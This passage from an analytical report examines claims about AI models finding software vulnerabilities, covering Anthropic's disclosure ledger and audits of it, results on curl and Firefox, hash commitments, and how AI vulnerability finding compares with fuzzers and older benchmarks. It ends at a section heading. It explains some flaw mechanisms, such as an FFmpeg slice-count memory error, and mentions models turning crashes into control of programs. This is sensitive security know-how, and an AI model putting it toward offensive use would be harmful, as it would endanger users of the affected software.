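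An earlier Anthropic projection of this kind did not hold up well. In April, reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if this rate held, Anthropic would have over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones. By May, people had confirmed the serious rating for only 69% of the real flaws (1,094 of 1,587). The two percentages measure slightly different things, because the first counts exact agreement at every severity level. But if most of the 198 reports had serious ratings, as Anthropic's selection implies, agreement fell by about 20 percentage points as reviewers worked through more reports.

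The projection could also be too low, because it leaves out any serious flaws among the 16,817 findings that the model rated medium or low, and reviewers sometimes raise a rating.

Anthropic's update opened with a larger number, more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities that it and its partners had found, most of them in the partners' own software. The update gave no review figures for the partners' share, so this number, its most prominent, was the hardest to check. Cloudflare, for example, had found 2,000 bugs and considered 400 serious. Its staff thought the false-positive rate was better than human testers', but the update does not give the rate.

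### VulnCheck's audit

Alongside these totals, Anthropic keeps a public ledger with an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the ledger with Anthropic's claims. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, so it benefits if customers think free data are unreliable. The ledger had 2,736 entries, of which 202 were fixed, 245 withdrawn and two duplicates. Nearly all the rest were waiting for a fix.

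Garrity questioned Anthropic's true-positive rate, then 91.4%, because more findings had been withdrawn than fixed. This comparison is weaker than it looks because a withdrawn entry need not be a false alarm. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it can be a retracted finding, a problem that somebody already knew about, or an entry that Anthropic edited and listed again under a new code. Even if all 245 withdrawn entries were false alarms, they would make up 9% of the ledger. The number of fixes was small mainly because maintainers had not finished their work, so it is little evidence of whether the reports were true.

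Garrity's severity figures are more damaging. Among findings that both the model and the maintainers rated, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Maintainers therefore agreed with at most 56% of the model's high or critical ratings. If maintainers of the other projects were equally strict, at most about 3,150 of the 6,202 reports would describe real flaws of that severity (6,202 × 0.906 × 0.56).

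Maintainers know how people use their software, but they too have a stake in the rating, because a lower one can spare them an emergency release. Garrity complained that the ledger gives no scoring details, such as whether an attacker needs an account, so outsiders cannot tell who is right in a particular case.

The audit also found that maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. These flaws were real, but the reports did nothing for users. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched findings, while the ledger showed 202. Flaws that were patched but still inside their disclosure period may explain part of the gap, but Garrity could not reconcile the lists.

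### The ledger in November

Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, as updated on 2 November, listed 37,966 candidate flaws found by Claude models. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them (17%) and confirmed 6,009 as real, a true-positive rate of 94.2%. The rate rose while the number of reviews more than tripled, which is good evidence against the worst rows of the projection table, at least on whether the flaws exist. The comparison with the earlier figures is imperfect because the November figures cover every severity level and several models.

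Anthropic also defines true positives generously, including flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because no attacker could reach them. Anthropic describes the count as only one proxy for impact and calls the number of patches more reliable, though slower to appear. Maintainers had patched 629 findings by then.

Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, 3,225 (63%) of them without a check by an outside firm. Anthropic says on the dashboard that these may contain false positives. The 94.2% therefore does not apply to most of the reports that maintainers received. Some totals had fallen since October because Anthropic found many duplicates among its reports and stopped counting them.

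The dashboard also compares the model's severity ratings with the firms' ratings for 1,868 findings. The model rated 1,430 of these high or critical, and the firms agreed that 1,373 (96%) were. In May the figure was 69%. The model may have improved, but the comparison covers only findings on the ledger. If a firm decides that a "critical" flaw is trivial, Anthropic has less reason to report it, so it may never reach the ledger. Using the 96% to estimate how many unreviewed findings are serious would repeat the mistake of treating a selected group as a random one.

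The same selection affects flaws that the model rated too low. The firms raised 38 of 438 medium and low ratings, nearly 9%, to high or critical. The share among all medium and low findings is probably smaller, because a flaw that turns out to be worse than expected is more likely to be reported.

### Two scans of curl

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a program and library for transferring data that has more than twenty billion installations in phones, cars and servers. He was offered access to Mythos Preview through Anthropic's programme. After delays, somebody else ran the model on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him the report. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) writes that it listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". His team examined them for several hours and accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others were false alarms about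 behaviour that curl's documentation describes, and one was an ordinary bug.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing", though he added that this was one project and the model might do better on others. He also praised the report's list of about twenty ordinary bugs, which contained hardly any false alarms, and wrote that AI tools in general are much better at finding flaws than older code analysers.

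The May scan of curl found one flaw but probably missed many, so its result did not show that curl had few left. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the October release would fix 22 vulnerabilities, and that his team had brought the date forward because one of them was significant. By November the project had confirmed 81 in 2026, though some of these came before the scan and others may be in newer code.

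In November curl joined OSS Scanner, a free service in which Anthropic scans open-source projects and sends them the results. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the first email listed 45 vulnerabilities. The curl team sorted them as follows:

| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

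The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

These results support two very different headline figures. Of the vulnerabilities the model reported, 11% were real, but it had found a real fault in 41 of 45 cases, or 91%. The second figure is almost the same as the true-positive rate that Anthropic reported in May. Stenberg similarly writes that the reports were of high quality but classed bugs as vulnerabilities much too readily.

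Severity was a smaller problem here than in Garrity's sample, since the scanner had rated 44 of the 45 reports low and the other medium. The curl team had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so it might have accepted more of them a year earlier.

### Firefox

All 112 Firefox reports that Anthropic sent Mozilla from its work with Claude Opus 4.6 described real faults, as the sanitizer had made almost certain. But Ben Asher and colleagues counted only 22 vulnerabilities, or 20% of the reports. If only vulnerabilities count, the Firefox and curl results are much closer than "all real" and "five out of 45" suggest. This comparison is a little unfair to the Firefox work, because Mozilla had asked for every crash, whereas Anthropic had presented all 45 curl reports as vulnerabilities.

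Mythos Preview's results were much stronger. Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws that Mozilla had found with the model. Sceptics soon noticed that the release's security notice had only 41 CVE entries, three of which credited Anthropic's staff. Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* relayed the suggestion that the rest were probably minor defects or faults that no attacker could reach.

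That guess was wrong. Mozilla later published severity ratings, and according to PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs no one had found*, 180 of the 271 flaws were high, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla combines flaws it finds itself into a few shared CVEs, so the number of CVEs was almost no guide to the number of flaws. The doubts were reasonable before Mozilla published the ratings, but the sceptics had assumed that missing information must be unfavourable.

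The 271 flaws are strong evidence because Mozilla both rated them and had to spend its own engineers' time fixing them. They made up most of the 423 Firefox security problems that Mozilla fixed in April, a record month according to The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose*. The total does not show how many runs the search took or how many suspected flaws the software discarded.

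### Why curl and Firefox gave different answers

Differences between the programs explain part of the gap. A browser runs code from any website its user visits, so an attacker has many ways to reach a memory error. Much of curl is a library that other programs call, and its documentation tells their programmers what they must check themselves. Three of the five reports in May failed because they concerned checks that the documentation leaves to those programmers. Firefox is also much larger than curl. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* reports that the Opus 4.6 search alone covered nearly 6,000 C++ files.

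Mozilla and curl also judge flaws differently. The curl team has abandoned the standard scoring system and, as Stenberg explains, decides severity using its members' knowledge of the program. One project may treat a flaw as a low-severity vulnerability while another treats it as an ordinary bug.

The number of flaws a tool finds also depends on earlier searches of the same code. Before Mythos Preview examined curl, other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in eight to ten months, including roughly a dozen confirmed vulnerabilities, so the easiest flaws were gone. Firefox had also been searched with AI, but for less time and with a weaker model. Mozilla had found earlier experiments with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 impractical because of false alarms.

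Differences in how findings were checked probably explain much of the gap in false reports. Mozilla's system builds and runs a test case, and drops any suspected flaw it cannot reproduce. The May scan of curl checked suspected flaws by rereading the source code, and found no memory-safety vulnerabilities. A sanitizer cannot determine whether a documented behaviour is a security flaw.

No experiment has separated these causes, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Even so, a forecaster should not treat either Firefox or curl as typical. Firefox is the closer comparison for a large C++ program that strangers can attack and AI has barely searched, while curl is closer for a small library that several AI tools have already examined.

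### The highlight reel and the disclosure rules

Ten days after Anthropic's April announcement, the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie compared the published examples to a "highlight reel" in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on Schneier on Security. They accepted that the examples were impressive but wanted to know how often the model had raised false alarms, which the 89% agreement on severity did not show. They pointed to research on similar models in which an AI that caught nearly every real bug also raised convincing false alarms about code that developers had already fixed.

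Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 50 of which contain a flaw. A model that catches all 50 but also flags 2% of the sound functions will produce 199 false reports, and only about one in five of its reports will be right. An announcement that described only the best of the 50 would leave out the false reports.

Anthropic argues that the 90-day disclosure period forces it to keep most findings secret, so published results always lag behind what the newest model can do. This is a good reason to withhold the details of a flaw, but not the total numbers of runs, false alarms and downgraded reports, which are of no use to an attacker. Anthropic published many such totals in May, when most of the flaws were still open. In doing so, it partly answered Schneier and Lie, since about 9% of the assessed reports were false, a far smaller share than in the example above. But Anthropic was paying the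 firms that assessed the reports and had chosen which reports they assessed.

Schneier was still dissatisfied in June, when he wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that there was "something fishy about the data", because maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws and counted 75 patches. That low number was less strange than he suggested, because the 90-day period had not run out, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and several had asked Anthropic to slow down.

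He also wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than other models. One reader replied that he could not know this without the data he was asking for. This objection applies to critics as much as to the lab, because selected examples that are too incomplete to show that a model is better are also too incomplete to show that it isn't.

The independent audits Schneier and Lie propose would avoid much of the conflict between keeping flaws secret and checking claims about them. An auditor bound to confidentiality could choose reports at random, examine unpatched flaws and publish only the totals. The outside firms already see such flaws, so the main change would be who selects the reports and who pays.

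### What a hash commitment proves

In April Anthropic offered the 15 fingerprints described earlier, called hashes, as another answer to the problem of secrecy. It computed them from the hidden documents with a public formula, SHA-3. Changing a single comma in a document would change its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second document with the same hash.

A matching hash ties the lab to one exact document, but it does not prove that the flaw is real or serious, that the model found it without help, or that nobody else knew about it. Readers have to judge those points from the document once it is public. The method also does not prevent selective reporting on its own. A lab could publish 100 hashes, release the documents behind the ten that turned out well and say nothing more about the rest. Readers can check for this by counting the hashes whose documents are still unpublished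 after their deadline.

Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each of the 15 hashes with its document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. That period ended by 20 August 2026 for any flaw Anthropic had reported by the day of the announcement. In mid-July the post still showed all 15 hashes and none of the documents. There is no confirmation that Anthropic has published the documents since.

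The ledger has a better record, after a slow start. In June, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) found that ten entries had passed the 90-day limit without being opened and that the FreeBSD flaw, Anthropic's best-known result, was missing. By November the ledger included the FreeBSD flaw, and Anthropic had opened entries for many other projects, each with the original document so that anyone could check it. The ledger uses a longer version of the formula and a different document format from the April hashes, so an open entry cannot confirm an April hash, even for the same flaw. To confirm one, Anthropic would have to publish the April file itself.

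The ledger's documents also contain the severity ratings from when Anthropic made the hash, so the company cannot later lower the model's rating to match the maintainer's and claim that the two agreed. With 7,349 entries, the ledger can support a claim about large numbers, which 15 hashes could not.

If Anthropic withdraws an entry before publishing the report behind it, outsiders see only the hash and a date, so they cannot tell a false alarm from an edited report. The dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared. Only an outside copy can prove when something was public. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), posted to a security mailing list in May, provides such a copy of the totals, including 1,596 reported vulnerabilities. Such copies are useful because Anthropic has revised some of its totals downwards.

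### The figures to ask for

A reader who wants to know whether a lab has selected its results should ask for the following figures. The last column gives what Anthropic had published by November 2026.

| Figure | Why it matters | Anthropic's record |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs and total cost, including failures | Shows what a success really costs | Given for a few searches, including OpenBSD, but not for Project Glasswing as a whole |
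| All candidates before any checking | Shows how much the published findings leave out | 37,966 |
| How the lab chose which reports to check | Shows whether the results apply to the rest | Priority to serious findings; no random sample mentioned |
| Shares of checked reports that are real, new and security flaws | Separates the 91% from the 11% in a case like curl | One combined rate, which includes known flaws and some that maintainers will not fix |
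| Severity according to the model, outside reviewers and maintainers | Shows how far the model exaggerates | Ratings for individual findings, but a summary only for the model and reviewers |
| Withdrawn reports, with reasons | Shows errors found after checking | Marked on the ledger, often without a reason |
| Results for each project, including those where the search found little | Prevents one good target from standing for all | Only for findings whose disclosure period has ended |

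The third row would take the least work to correct. If Anthropic had drawn 200 reports at random from the 4,450 that people had not yet assessed in May, and the firms had checked them, Anthropic could have estimated the share of serious flaws to within about seven percentage points, and the projected total to within roughly 310 flaws. The check would have taken about a ninth as much reviewing as the firms had already done.

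## Comparing the result with fuzzers and other existing tools

To judge how much a lab's model contributed, a forecaster needs to know what the best existing method would have found in the same code with the same money and expertise. Labs have seldom measured this baseline, and without it, even a full record of runs, false alarms and severity ratings doesn't show how much the model added. If a fuzzer would have found the same flaws for $50, the announcement mainly shows that nobody had tested the program properly. Fuzzing researchers have spent years trying to compare their own tools fairly, and a forecaster can check a lab's comparison for the mistakes they made.

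### A fair trial

Suppose a lab wants to show that its model is better than a fuzzer at finding flaws in the photo library. Both should search the same version of the library with the same features switched on, and the same sanitizer should confirm what they find. Both should get the same amount of money rather than time, because an hour of running a large model costs far more than an hour of processor time. The budget should include preparation, so if engineers spend a week on the model's scaffold, somebody should also spend a week on the fuzzer's entry points and sample pictures.

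The AI system and the fuzzer both depend partly on chance, so the lab should run each of them many times and report how much the results varied. It should count distinct flaws rather than crashes, since one flaw can cause thousands of different crashes. The fuzzer should be a current one, and one good fuzzer is usually enough. Hassler and colleagues tested 13 fuzzers that together found 43 flaws, and one of them, AFL++, found 37 of those.

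### Crashes, lucky runs and weak rivals

In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), Klees, Ruef and colleagues examined 32 papers on fuzzing and found problems with the experiments in every one. To see whether the problems mattered, they ran more than 50,000 processor-hours of experiments, mainly comparing the fuzzer AFL with a modified version called AFLFast. On a program called nm, one run of AFL produced just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one run of AFLFast about 800. But over 30 runs, the medians were 400 for AFL and about 1,250 for AFLFast. Nearly three-fifths of the papers seem to have compared single runs, so they could have ranked the wrong fuzzer first.

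The choice of starting files affected the result even more. AFLFast found over 1,000 crashing inputs in nm when it started with an empty file, but only 24 when it started with a small set of real samples, about the same as AFL's 23. The length of the run could also reverse the result. In one test, AFL was ahead after six hours, but AFLFast was ahead after 24 hours.

The fuzzer AFL labels a crash "unique" if the input took a new route through the program. Klees and colleagues collected 57,142 such crashes in one program, then applied the fixes the program's developers had made since. Nine fixes stopped all the crashes. A lab could therefore accurately report thousands of unique crashes after finding only a few flaws.

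Six years later, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing*, checked whether researchers had followed this advice. They drew 150 papers at random from 289 published between 2018 and 2023. In 23% of them, the researchers left out a relevant rival or the tool their own was built on. In 63% they used no statistical test, and in another 15% they used one with five or fewer runs per tool. If two tools get three runs each, the six results can be ranked by tool in 20 ways, and in two of these every run of one tool beats every run of the other. That happens by chance 10% of the time, so a standard rank test on three runs per tool can never reach the usual 5% threshold.

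Schloegel and colleagues also looked up 339 CVEs that 35 of the papers claimed as proof of real-world impact. Developers had acknowledged or fixed 43% of them, and another 26% were still hidden from the public. Of the CVEs that anyone could check, developers had acknowledged or fixed 58%. Maintainers had ignored many of the rest, including some in projects abandoned years before.

The researchers then examined eight of the fuzzers more closely. Five of the cases show how an advantage can shrink or disappear:

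| Fuzzer | Advantage by the original method | What Schloegel and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| MemLock | Many more "unique" crashes than AFL | Three flaws in three programs, against four for AFL |
| FuzzJIT | Ran 16 to 33% more of the code than its rival | Ran 2 to 12% less, probably because the original test used an outdated rival |
| DARWIN | Ran the most code in 15 of 19 programs | Clearly did so in 4 of 18 |
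| FishFuzz | Ran 8.4% more code in one program | 1.7% more, once the measurement no longer favoured it |
| SoFi | Seven vulnerabilities in major browser engines | The browsers' developers had rejected all seven |

These eight are not a fair sample, because Schloegel and colleagues chose papers whose experiments had already caught their attention. The random sample of 150 is better evidence of how common the weaknesses were.

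The fuzzer DARWIN uses an evolutionary algorithm to choose how it alters its inputs. Schloegel and colleagues replaced the algorithm's choices with random ones and found no significant difference. In an AI system that combines a model with a fuzzer, the model might also make no significant difference, and replacing its choices with random ones would show this.

Coverage, the amount of code a fuzzer runs, is a poor substitute for counting the flaws it finds. Böhme's keynote *Benchmarks Are Our Measure of Progress* (2025) returned to an experiment with ten fuzzers and 24 programs. Fuzzers that ran more code generally found more bugs, but when two fuzzers differed significantly on both measures, the one that ran more code found fewer bugs on 10 to 15% of the programs.

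All of this research is about older tools. Labs now avoid some of the worst errors. For example, Anthropic removes duplicates, and Mozilla rated the Firefox flaws itself. But a comparison with a badly prepared fuzzer would still be as misleading as it was in 2018.

### Neural fuzzers

Machine learning had a disputed success in this field before large language models. Neuzz, a fuzzer published in 2019, trains a small neural network to imitate how a program's decisions depend on the bytes of its input. It then uses the network to choose which bytes to change. Its designers reported large gains over AFL and other fuzzers.

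Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (2023) could not reproduce the original results for neural fuzzers. In 30 runs on each of 23 programs, plain AFL, a conventional fuzzer, did better than Neuzz, a neural one, on 20 of the programs. They blamed outdated or incorrect methods in the original experiments. They also found that modern conventional fuzzers did better than neural fuzzers, even though the neural fuzzers used extra computing power.

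Neuzz's designers disagreed. In *When Revisiting is Wrong!*, She, Pei and colleagues (2024) listed several errors in the replication, including an initialisation bug, a program that crashed and mistakes in collecting the training data and results. They reported that Neuzz did better than AFL once these were corrected. Their test covered only four programs, with five runs each, and they had a reputation to defend, but others can check the published code for the bugs. A separate study, *Evaluating and Improving Neural Program Smoothing Based Fuzzing*, tested Neuzz and a related tool on 28 projects and found that their performance could be unstable.

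The advantage of neural fuzzers is therefore unproven, but not disproved. A failed replication also needs checking, and a forecaster who accepted the 2023 result without looking for a reply would have been too confident.

### The fall from 68% to 3%

Other researchers trained language models to label a single function as vulnerable or safe. The models' scores looked good until Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, examined the data. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of warnings that are right with the share of flaws the model catches. One model, StarCoder2, scored 68.26% on the popular BigVul dataset and 3.09% on PrimeVul, their own cleaner dataset.

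Wrong labels were one cause. BigVul labelled every function changed by a security fix as vulnerable, although developers often tidy up neighbouring code at the same time. Only 25% of a sample of its supposedly vulnerable functions were actually vulnerable. Duplication was another cause, because 12.7% of BigVul's vulnerable test functions also appeared in the training data. Researchers had also split the older datasets at random, so a model could train on later code and be tested on earlier code. PrimeVul removed the duplicates and put the newest code in the test set.

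The PrimeVul dataset has 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 safe ones, so a program that called everything safe would be right 97% of the time and find no vulnerabilities. Ding and colleagues therefore added a harder test that paired vulnerable functions with their repaired versions. GPT-4 did no better than guessing on this test. They concluded that the field was "a long way" from useful detection with such models.

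Later results on PrimeVul seem to contradict one another. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025) reports F1 scores of about 20% for the best models, compared with about 4% for random guessing. A simple classifier that used only code metrics, such as a function's size and complexity, did about as well as the language models. But *TREAT* (2025) reports a score of 73.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.

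The difference probably comes more from the test than from the model. Claude Sonnet 4 answered correctly 69.5% of the time, and the two figures can both be true only if at least 43% of the functions in that test were vulnerable. Only 3% of the functions in the full dataset are vulnerable, so a model with the same false alarm rate would score far lower there.

The paired test remained hard. According to *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026), the best model without special training got about 22% of pairs right. Flipping a coin for each function would get both right in 25% of pairs, although the model also had to give a correct explanation. One system reached 64% on a set of PrimeVul pairs. It used several agents and began by writing out what the code was supposed to do.

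These scores are a bad guide to what agents can do now. PrimeVul gives a model one function and no way to run it, while an agent can read the whole project and test whether a suspected flaw is real. Two years after Ding and colleagues published their pessimistic conclusion, Mozilla was fixing flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox. Their criticism of the data was right, but it would have been a mistake to read their conclusion as a forecast of what language models could do.

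### Google's AFL run on SQLite

In November 2024 Google published *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, one of the few direct comparisons that a lab has made. The paper describes how an agent called Big Sleep found a memory error in SQLite after Google's team gave the agent recent code changes and asked it to look for related flaws that remained. SQLite's developers fixed the error the day they heard of it, before it reached an official release.

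The team then asked why fuzzers had missed the flaw. OSS-Fuzz tested a version of SQLite built without the optional feature that contained the flaw, so it could not have found it. The team therefore switched the feature on and ran AFL for the equivalent of 150 hours on one processor core. AFL still did not find the flaw, although its sample inputs contained the necessary keywords.

This was a better comparison than most labs have offered, but the computing budget was tiny. Google's whole AFL run used about 35 cents of electricity, at Hassler and colleagues' estimate of 0.23 cents per core-hour. In their own work, Hassler and colleagues gave each fuzzer 480 core-hours per entry point. AFL is also poorly suited to SQL, the text language that SQLite reads, because random changes usually turn a valid command into nonsense. Google's team acknowledged that a fuzzer built for the target would probably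 have been at least as effective as the agent at the time. Big Sleep had found a real flaw that existing testing had missed, but the experiment did not show that the agent was the better method.

### The 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg

FFmpeg is a library that many video services use to read and write video, and researchers have fuzzed it heavily. In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a flaw in it that "every fuzzer and human" had missed. The flaw is in the code for H.264, a common video format. The underlying mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability.

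H.264 divides each picture into slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table showing which slice each part of the picture belongs to. The table uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice yet". Ordinary videos have only a few slices per picture, but if a picture has 65,536, one of them gets that number and FFmpeg writes a few bytes outside the memory it reserved. Carlini and colleagues did not consider the flaw critical and thought it would be hard to exploit.

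A coverage-guided fuzzer would fail here because the 500th slice runs the same code as the fifth, so adding slices doesn't increase coverage as the file gets closer to triggering the flaw. The fuzzer would also have to build an unusually large file, and fuzzers work fastest on small ones. A model that reads the code can notice that the slice counter can hold numbers too large for the table. A specialist could write a generator that produces pictures with huge numbers of slices, and a fuzzer using it might find the flaw quickly, but a specialist who thought of doing so would already have done most of the work of finding the flaw.

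Carlini and colleagues present the flaw as evidence of a qualitative difference between language models and older tools. For this flaw, the mechanism supports them. The statement that fuzzers missed it supports them much less, because it is true of every flaw still present in a program that people have fuzzed for years. Developers have already fixed the ones that fuzzers found. If fuzzers had searched FFmpeg after the model, they might likewise have found flaws that the model missed. What the statement proves depends on the reason for the miss:

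| Why fuzzers missed the flaw | What the miss shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tested version left out the faulty code, or no entry point led to it | Nothing about the fuzzer's search, though the model saved somebody the work of setting it up | SQLite in OSS-Fuzz |
| The code was new | Fuzzers had little time to find the flaw | SQLite before its release |
| Fuzzers ran the code but never created the conditions for an error | The model can search in a way that the fuzzer cannot | Probably FFmpeg |
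| The error occurred but nothing reported it | The testers lacked a suitable sanitizer or other check | A logic flaw that causes no crash |

A lab can usually tell which row applies by checking whether fuzzers ran the faulty line. OSS-Fuzz publishes coverage reports for its projects, so outsiders can often check too.

### Crash tests without a fuzzer

Anthropic could easily have included a fuzzer in its test on roughly 7,000 entry points, which came from OSS-Fuzz and needed no further preparation for fuzzing. But Carlini and colleagues compared Mythos Preview only with Anthropic's earlier models, so the results don't show whether any of these models was better than a fuzzer.

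The ten programs that Mythos Preview hijacked provide some indirect evidence. They were fully patched, and Google fuzzes them continuously, so years of fuzzing had not led to fixes for the flaws it exploited. The 595 milder crashes are harder to interpret, because some may come from faults that fuzzers had already reported but developers had not yet fixed.

Anthropic could have afforded the missing experiment. Running a fuzzer for 24 hours on each entry point would take 168,000 core-hours, which would cost $8,400 at an assumed rental price of five cents per core-hour. That is less than half of what Anthropic spent searching OpenBSD. Anthropic could then have graded both sets of crashes on its five-tier scale. A fuzzer would probably have done badly at the top tier, because it searches for crashes but does not turn them into control of the program, so comparing the number of distinct flaws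 would have been fairer.

### Agents and fuzzers on the same flaws

The best side-by-side evidence comes from the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, where the seven AI systems together found 22 planted flaws that an ordinary fuzzer, run later, missed. Judging by the totals, the fuzzer also found two flaws that all seven systems missed.

This comparison favours the AI systems because it pools the results of seven of them against a single fuzzer, but researchers also gave the fuzzer an advantage by running it under easier conditions. The AI systems ran fuzzers themselves, so the 22 extra flaws reflect language models and fuzzing together, not language models alone.

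Such combinations may be more useful than either method alone. *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) describes how Google used a language model to write new entry points for 272 open-source projects. Ordinary fuzzers then used them to find 26 vulnerabilities, including one in OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades. Google's team believed fuzzers could not have found it through the entry points people had written. The fuzzer found the flaw only because the model had removed the obstacle described in the first row of the table above.

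Whether the model or the fuzzer contributed more matters to forecasters, though not to defenders, because a system that depends mainly on its fuzzer will not improve much when a better model comes out. A lab can measure this by running its system with the model switched off, then with the fuzzer switched off, on the same budget. Without those runs, the 26 flaws in Google's result can fairly be credited to either AI or fuzzing.

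### What $10,000 would buy

Anthropic's search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000. It found the 16-year-old flaw and several others that Carlini and colleagues considered important, and FFmpeg's developers had fixed three of these by the time of the announcement. At five cents per core-hour, $10,000 would buy 200,000 core-hours of fuzzing, or one core running for almost 23 years. Someone who owned the machines and paid only for electricity, at the rate Hassler and colleagues used, could run more than four million core-hours for the same amount.

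The value of that much fuzzing depends on how much fuzzing the program has already had. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four processor-years of experiments on almost 300 programs and found that when the number of machines grew exponentially, the number of new flaws grew only linearly. For example, each further flaw might require twice as many machines. Extra machines do greatly speed up finding the same flaws. With 512 machines, a fuzzer could repeat in under a minute what had taken one machine nearly six hours.

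A fuzzer hits some flaws much more easily than others. If a random input has probability *p* of triggering a particular flaw, the chance of finding that flaw in *n* inputs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The fuzzer finds the flaws with a high *p* early. The remaining flaws have smaller and smaller probabilities, so each takes far more inputs than the last.

Suppose that each doubling of the total fuzzing time finds one more flaw. If a program has already had *H* core-hours of fuzzing, then *E* additional core-hours should find about this many new flaws:

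new flaws = log₂(1 + *E* ÷ *H*)

| Earlier fuzzing (core-hours) | New flaws for $10,000 | Cost of the next flaw | Cost of the next three flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.7 | $50 | $350 |
| 200,000 | 1.0 | $10,000 | $70,000 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.14 | $100,000 | $700,000 |
| 20,000,000 | 0.014 | $1,000,000 | $7,000,000 |

If 25 cores have fuzzed a program continuously for nine years, it has had about two million core-hours of fuzzing. Finding three more flaws by fuzzing would cost around $700,000, or 70 times as much as Anthropic's search. In a program that has barely been fuzzed, finding three flaws this way would cost $350, and using the model would be a waste of money unless writing the fuzzer's entry points took a lot of expensive labour. The two methods cost the same after about 29,000 core-hours of earlier fuzzing, a little over three years on one core.

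That threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If each doubling found only half a flaw, it would fall to about 3,200 core-hours. If computing were priced at the cost of electricity alone, it would rise to about 620,000. The comparison also depends on how well the fuzzing is managed. In a simulation of continuous fuzzing in *Raise or Check?* (2026), finding a vulnerability took between about 92 and 680 sessions, depending on how the operators divided sessions among changes to the code. A well-run fuzzing programme could therefore find far more vulnerabilities than a careless one with the same budget.

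Böhme and Falk's result also has limits at this scale, because they calculated what faster machines would have done from recorded runs rather than using thousands of machines. Most of the runs lasted six hours. When they continued for three months on one program, an XML reader, progress sped up unexpectedly, as if the fuzzer had reached a new part of the program. *UltraFuzz* (2020) raises a different objection, reporting that well-coordinated machines can make progress faster than their number would suggest. Coordination would then reduce the computing that fuzzing needs, but unless its benefit grew exponentially, each further flaw would still take much more computing to find than the one before.

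Other research also suggests that fuzzing has diminishing returns. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment in which coverage grew roughly with the logarithm of time. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) presents a mathematical model in which the simplest kind of fuzzer stops finding flaws after a few months, while more creative methods are still finding them ten years later. This result depends on the model's assumptions and is not a measurement, but the FFmpeg case is consistent with it.

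A new method can therefore do better than an old one on the same budget, even if the old one is cheaper per attempt. If one random input in 10¹⁵ triggers a flaw, a fuzzer testing 1,000 inputs per second per core would need about 280 million core-hours on average to find it, costing $14 million. A model with a one in 200 chance of finding the same flaw in a $33 run would cost about $6,600. If one input in a billion triggers the flaw, the fuzzer would cost only $14, while the model might still cost about $6,600.

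The model probably has diminishing returns too. If a lab runs it repeatedly on the same code, the model will find the easy flaws first, and each new one will cost more to find. Mythos Preview's first scan of curl, which several other AI tools had already searched, found one confirmed vulnerability. A lab that found several flaws in FFmpeg with its first $10,000 should not expect to find as many with its second. At some point, the next $10,000 would again be better spent on something else, such as new entry points for a fuzzer.

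## What outsiders found when they repeated or tested the work

Other AI models are as important a baseline as fuzzers. If cheap public models can find the same flaws as Claude Mythos Preview, attackers already have much of its ability, and Anthropic's limits on access protect people less than they seem to. Several security companies and researchers tested this in the weeks after the April announcement. Some reported that public models could recover most of what Mythos Preview had found, while others reported that public models could not find two of the best-known flaws it had found. Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks, which were of four kinds.

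| Task | What the model receives | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The function that contains a known flaw | The model understands the flaw once somebody has located it |
| Search | A whole file or project that contains a known flaw | The model can locate the flaw among sound code |
| New discovery | Current software, with no known answer | The model can find flaws that people and other tools have missed |
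| Exploitation | A known flaw and a test machine | The model can turn the flaw into an attack under the test's conditions |

### Eight models and one FreeBSD function

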